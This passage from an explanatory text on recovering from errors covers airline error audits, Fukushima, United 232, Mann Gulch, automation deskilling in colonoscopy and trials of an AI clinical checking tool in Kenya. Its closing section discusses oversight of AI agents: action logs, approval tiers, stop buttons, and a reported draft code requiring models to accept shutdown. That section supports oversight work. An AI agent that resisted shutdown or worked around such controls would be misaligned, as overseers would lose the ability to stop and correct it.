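Airlines have collected much more evidence of this kind. Since the 1990s, trained observers have sat in the cockpit on routine flights and recorded what crews do, on the promise that nobody will be punished. Merritt and Klinect analysed 4,532 such flights from 2002 to 2006. The observers recorded 13,675 errors, about three per flight, and only a fifth of flights had none. Crews may make more errors on unobserved flights, since pilots probably take more care when watched.

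About 25 per cent of the errors had consequences, meaning that they led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or height. It is tempting to conclude that crews recovered from the other 75 per cent. But crews either did not detect or did not respond to about 45 per cent of errors. Even if every error with consequences was among those, that leaves

45 − 25 = 20 per cent

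of all errors that did no harm although nobody did anything about them. Crews therefore corrected at most 55 per cent. The rest of the apparent success came from errors that did not matter on that flight, though some of them might on another.

Some types of error were much more likely to have consequences than others. Procedural errors, such as a missed call or checklist item, made up about half of all errors but a little under a quarter of those with consequences. Errors in handling the aircraft made up a third of all errors and three quarters of those with consequences. These shares imply that about 12 per cent of procedural errors had consequences, compared with about 56 per cent of handling errors. An airline that wants fewer dangerous situations should therefore worry more about the loss of manual flying skill than about its total number of errors.

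More recent figures are similar. James Klinect told a 2013 conference that nearly all of more than 20,000 observed flights had included an error and about 35 per cent had included some deviation (Werfelman, 2013, *Intentionally Noncompliant*). On 4 per cent of flights the approach to landing was unstable, for example because the aircraft was too fast. Crews made the standard recovery, abandoning the landing and trying again, in only 3 per cent of unstable approaches. They landed without incident in 87 per cent, and too long, too short or well off the centreline in the other 10 per cent.

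A pilot who continues an unstable approach usually lands without an accident and may come to accept the practice as safe, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings.

### Three conditions for stepping in

Leveson, drawing on the Danish engineer Rasmussen, gives three conditions that a system's design must meet before people can recover from a hazard. They must have the information to detect that something has gone wrong, accurate information about the system's current state soon enough to prevent a loss, and some means of intervening. For example, if a patient reacts badly to a drug, the nurse must learn of the reaction while someone can still reverse it, and the ward must stock whatever reverses it.

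The design of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan made all three depend on electricity. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the basement that held the electrical supply equipment. The operators knew they had lost power and were in danger. But they had also lost the instruments that could have shown what was happening inside the reactors and most of the equipment they needed to respond.

The running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, before the tsunami arrived, so Leveson is wrong to write that the flood stopped the operators from shutting down the nuclear reaction. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, and without power the operators could not keep it cool. Her broader point still holds, because the operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but the design had left them without the information or means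 they needed.

The instruments and cooling were lost through a common-cause failure. Placing some of the power supply above the water's reach would have helped recovery more than extra training.

### Two improvised recoveries

Crews sometimes find a way to intervene that the designers never intended. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart in flight. The American accident investigator, the NTSB (1990), reported that fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls, so this was another common-cause failure.

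The pilots could still steer roughly by giving one of the two remaining engines more thrust than the other, though the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* describes the aircraft as only minimally controllable. Malnic and Kendall's *Struggle to Gain Control of Jet Told*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a training instructor joined them in the cockpit to help. About 44 minutes after the engine failed, the aircraft crashed during an attempted landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 111 of the 296 people on board died.

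The crew could not correct the fault, but they stabilised the aircraft just enough to reach a runway. They barely met Leveson's conditions, and did so partly by luck, because the engines provided a crude substitute for the controls and an expert happened to be available.

Forty years earlier, thirteen men died in a forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, although their foreman had found a way to survive it. Weick (1993) recounts in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* that the crew expected a "10:00 fire", one they could control by ten the next morning. When the fire turned and raced towards them, the foreman, Wag Dodge, lit a second fire in the grass ahead. It burned away the fuel and left a patch of ash that the main fire could not burn. Dodge lay down in the ash and called the others to join him, but they ran past, and only two of them outran the fire.

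Weick argues that the men's understanding of the situation and the structure of the crew collapsed together. Once the fire stopped resembling anything they knew, they no longer acted as a crew with a leader, and then had nobody to help them understand why their foreman was lighting a fire in their path. Dodge had detected the hazard in time and had a means of escape, so he met all three of Leveson's conditions, but his men could not use the same escape because they did not understand it. When recovery depends on several people, they have to share an understanding of what is happening, or at least trust the person who has one.

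The two cases differ in more than teamwork. The United crew had three quarters of an hour to work out what was happening. Dodge's men had only moments, and no one had taught them about escape fires. A man who had seen one in training could have recognised it without trusting Dodge's judgement, so poor preparation explains much of what Weick attributes to a collapse of understanding.

### Preparing for recovery

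The United crew's 44 minutes are an example of slack, the spare time or capacity that lets people recover before a loss. Designers and managers can create slack deliberately. Werfelman reports that some airlines have kept unstable approaches below 1 per cent of flights. They typically require an aircraft to be stable by 1,500 feet above the airport, whereas the observers' definition applies from 1,000 feet in cloud. At a descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute, the extra 500 feet gives the crew about half a minute more to correct the speed or abandon the landing. These airlines also talk to pilots who have flown unstable approaches, so the earlier limit may not be the only reason for their low rates.

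Managers can also remove slack without noticing. Leveson describes American hospitals moving complex procedures to outpatient units to save money. Such a unit may have less emergency equipment and be far from the hospital's crisis team. It may also close at a fixed hour, which creates pressure to hurry the last procedures of the day. Even if its surgeons make no more errors than before, the harm doubles if they fail to recover from twice as many.

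Simulators let crews practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to create on purpose. Helmreich recommends them for whole crews, because pilots need feedback on how they work together as well as on how they fly. He warns that the effect of crew training wears off unless people repeat it. After observers at Continental Airlines found problems with checklists and unstable approaches in 1996, the airline gave all its pilots a one-day course in managing errors. By 2000, approaches that broke its rules had fallen by 70 per cent, according to Merritt and Klinect. The course may account for only part of the fall, because the airline had also set up committees to work on problems such as its lack of clear guidelines on when to abandon an approach.

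Even good simulations prepare people best for emergencies that somebody has imagined. For unforeseen emergencies, Weick names four sources of resilience: improvisation, "virtual" roles, an attitude of wisdom, and respectful interaction. In a virtual role system, each member keeps everyone's jobs in mind and can take over any of them if a colleague is lost. Wisdom means knowing that one's understanding may be incomplete, and so questioning a strange order or reading. These ideas fit the Mann Gulch fire well, but Weick derived them from it, and one fire cannot show how much they would help elsewhere.

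Spare roles are the easiest of these to organise. The aircraft carriers cross-trained their crews, and Weick and Sutcliffe later included this in the habit they called commitment to resilience. On the United flight, the extra expert was there by chance. A hospital can plan for one by keeping a second anaesthetist on call and authorising any nurse to summon them. With that arrangement, the nurses in the ear operation could have brought in help without confronting the man who had fallen asleep.

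Reversible actions reduce the need for all of this. Leveson's simplest example is the "undo" button. A surgeon can sometimes clamp a vessel and watch the effect before cutting it, since a clamp is easy to release. Doctors can start a drug at a low dose, and engineers can keep an old system running until the new one has proved reliable. Each of these precautions takes time or money, and they are most worthwhile when the next step will be hard to reverse.

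### When recovery is impossible

Some actions leave no chance to recover. When the Therac-25 gave a patient a massive overdose of radiation, the operator could have stopped a second dose, but nobody could undo the first. The share of errors not recovered in the formula is then 1, so the harm rate equals the error rate. Training people to respond faster makes no difference, so the organisation has to prevent the error or, as Leveson would prefer, eliminate the hazard.

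The same applies when a loss would be too large to accept even once. Suppose a plant's operators recover from 99 per cent of dangerous errors. With one such error a year, they can expect a disaster about once a century. A company that runs 50 such plants can expect one every two years, although each control room has an excellent record. Raising the recovery rate to 99.9 per cent could help, but it means eliminating nine tenths of the remaining failures, which are likely to be the ones where the operators had too little time or no means to act.

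## Recovery when AI tools do the work

People recover best from trouble in work they do every day. When a machine takes over that work, they still have to step in if it fails, but they have had less practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the consequences in process plants and aircraft cockpits.

Bainbridge wrote that designers may automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, including taking control when the automation can't handle a situation. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a screen may over-correct and make the plant oscillate. The operator then can't easily tell whether the oscillations come from the original fault or from the corrections, and also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by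 hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't.

Watching a machine do the work does not maintain these skills, and people are bad at watching. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them write down the readings does not help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She also reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned in years of manual work, and that their successors would have no chance to learn those skills.

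The crash of Air France Flight 447 closely fits this description. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of the Airbus A330 as it flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night, without the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigator, the BEA, found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

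The stall warning, as well as lack of practice, contributed to the crash. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and it sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action appeared to bring the danger back. Bainbridge had written that automatic systems should "fail obviously". Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at high altitude and kept control, so the same failure did not have to end in a crash.

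### Do doctors lose the skill?

Deskilling is easier to measure in colonoscopy than in aviation. Doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals record each doctor's detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

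*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

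But the doctors also became busier between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The same 19 doctors did 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74 per cent more than in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking.

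The examinations with AI give some support to the workload explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier, although the fall could be due to chance. A heavier workload would lower detection with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already become worse at working without it.

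Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since tested for it by following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

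| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After adjustment, these doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, their detection would have fallen from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors also had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some deskilling.

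A Japanese hospital put the software in half its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that detection in the rooms without it did not decline over three years. Here too, the doctors may have improved with time for unrelated reasons.

The results may not conflict. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had got used to searching less hard but could still find adenomas as well as before. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI, which fits that explanation.

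In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation", because a doctor who leaves the spotting to software may take more care to expose the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and cited aviation research in which automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

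How much such a loss matters depends on how often doctors have to work without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. Suppose the tool is available for 95 per cent of examinations and doctors do 6 points worse in the rest. The average change is

0.95 × 8.1 − 0.05 × 6 ≈ 7.4 points.

If the doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost 6 points, the real benefit of AI is only 2.1 points, and the average gain shrinks to about 1.7. Even then, doctors would find more adenomas overall. But an average is a poor measure of safety on an airliner, where a pilot's failure to take over even once can kill everyone on board.

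The purpose of finding more adenomas is to reduce bowel cancer and deaths from it. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra growths found with AI are very small, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces either.

### Errors in circulation

AI tools can also increase the number of errors that people have to recover from at once. That number is

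errors in circulation = decisions per day × error rate × days until detection.

A tool that makes 1,000 decisions a day, gets 1 per cent of them wrong and runs for 30 days before anyone notices leaves

1,000 × 0.01 × 30 = 300 errors

to trace. A more accurate tool will not necessarily leave fewer. If an update cuts the error rate to 0.1 per cent, but staff who hardly ever see an error now take 300 days to notice the fault, there are still 300 errors in circulation. Incident reports and regular checks of patients' results help by shortening the time to detection.

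The 300 errors are scattered among 30,000 decisions. If nobody can tell which decisions are wrong, staff have to review all of them, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

Twenty-five doctors who each made 40 decisions a day with the same error rate would also leave 300 errors after 30 days. Those errors would have many different causes, so finding one error would reveal little about the rest. But a tool's errors often share a cause. If the heparin tool went wrong because the laboratory renamed a blood test, the hospital could find every affected patient within minutes by searching for that test, provided it had recorded the tool's inputs.

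An error cannot always be corrected once it has been traced. A patient who got too much heparin a month ago has either bled or recovered, and the hospital can only tell them what happened. A wrong repeat prescription for blood pressure tablets, though, may still be worth changing.

Errors can also spread. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an AI system with a lasting memory may store something false and later reuse it as established knowledge. If software copies each of the 300 errors into two other records, staff must correct 900 entries.

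### AI that catches people's errors

AI can also catch people's errors before they cause harm. A clinician in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that she would normally have sent home a child who turned out to have a heart problem. She credits an AI tool that checks her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication.

The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. When an officer finishes a section of the electronic record, the language model GPT-4o reviews it in the background. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can choose to open. The officer must read a red alert before continuing, but still makes the decision.

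*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinical officers. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment.

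The study also reports that the tool prevented about one treatment error per 14 visits. Together with the 13 per cent reduction, this implies that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 per cent of visits, so reviewers still judged the treatment flawed in about half of the visits where officers had AI.

The reviewers saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write more down could improve the ratings more than the care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about six in ten patients did not respond. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

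At first the officers ignored many alerts. To measure this, Penda also ran the tool for the comparison group, recording the alerts without showing them. In both groups, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, asked respected colleagues to coach the others, and showed officers how they ranked. Unresolved alerts fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the comparison group. In the first month, before the coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent and could have been due to chance.

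Penda first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check earlier.

The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert also fell over time among officers with the tool, from 45 to 35 per cent, but not in the comparison group. The officers with the tool seem to have gained skill rather than lost it, although some may have learned to write notes that avoided alerts. The figures come from visits with the tool switched on, so they don't show how these officers would perform without it.

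*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested patient outcomes in a larger trial at all 16 clinics. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0 per cent of patients whose officers did not. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

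After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, and neither shows a clear effect. The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

Expert reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had the AI tool. Better decisions may have had little room to improve outcomes, because treatment failed for only about 20 patients in 1,000 even without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays.

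The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Much of the tool's possible benefit was therefore lost after it had detected an error.

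*The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar work in nuclear power, aviation, shipping, healthcare and other fields. Some models look for patterns in past errors, while others estimate the chance of a future error from factors such as fatigue or task complexity. Newer ones recommend actions to operators in real time. Gursel and colleagues conclude that these methods can be useful. But a model may predict errors well and still not prevent accidents, for example if operators ignore its warnings, as Penda's officers did.

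Gursel and colleagues cite estimates that human error contributes to 70 to 90 per cent of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. These figures do not count the times people noticed a fault and prevented an accident, so they cannot show how many accidents would remain if machines replaced the operators.

### Keeping a way back

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues want doctors to have regular sessions with the AI switched off, and hospitals to measure performance separately with and without it. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (2026) recommends rehearsing emergencies in which the AI is unavailable and people have to rely on their own judgement.

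The Polish study casts some doubt on whether regular practice without the software is enough to maintain doctors' skills. The software was off for 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the second period, almost half, yet the doctors' detection rate still fell. Either the fall had another cause or practice alone was not enough.

Feedback may be what was missing, since a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Bainbridge thought operators' knowledge develops only through using it and getting feedback on whether it works. To get feedback, a doctor could search a recorded examination alone and then see what the software and a colleague had found. None of the colonoscopy studies tested this.

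A hospital also needs a fallback for doing the work without the tool. For heparin, this might be a printed dosing table and enough pharmacists who know how to use it. The hospital can test the fallback by switching the tool off on a quiet day and recording how long each dose takes and how many doses need correcting, though a fallback that works for ten patients may fail for a hundred.

The right fallback depends on how much time people will have to respond. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its pilots or its equipment have to stabilise it. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. She wrote that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

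When an update causes errors, the hospital or vendor can go back to the previous version. This stops the update from causing new errors but doesn't correct those already made. Going back can also fail if something else has changed in the meantime, such as the name of a blood test. Penda designed AI Consult so that one language model could be swapped for another, which should make going back easier. Software engineers routinely use fallbacks and rollbacks, but the Penda studies were not designed to measure how well either would work in a clinic.

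Penda logged more than 8,000 checks a day, recording what officers typed, what alerts the tool produced and what the final record contained. Managers found from these logs that officers were leaving good alerts unresolved. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that AI agents also log the evidence behind each action, any signs of uncertainty and the rule that permitted the action. Investigators could then search for every action that relied on the same faulty evidence.

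Kasneci and Kasneci also propose stricter controls on agents as the risk of an action increases. An agent in a clinic might send appointment reminders without asking, need a person's approval to change a prescription, and need an independent check before deleting a record. The clinic could also keep deleted records for 30 days, which would make deletion reversible. Kasneci and Kasneci report no trial of these controls.

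Someone must also be able to stop an agent during a task. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the draft is not evidence that models will comply.

A stop button also has to meet Leveson's conditions for intervention, which include information that arrives in time. If an agent changes ten records a second and a person takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and react, the agent will have changed

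10 × 30 = 300 records

before it stops. Limiting it to one change a second would reduce that to 30.

Stopping an AI agent halfway through a task can create a new hazard. An agent interrupted while updating 500 prescriptions might leave half the patients on the new dose and half on the old one, with nobody sure who is on which. Engineers can prevent this by having the agent prepare all the changes before the software applies them together. Stopping the agent while it is still preparing them then leaves every prescription unchanged.
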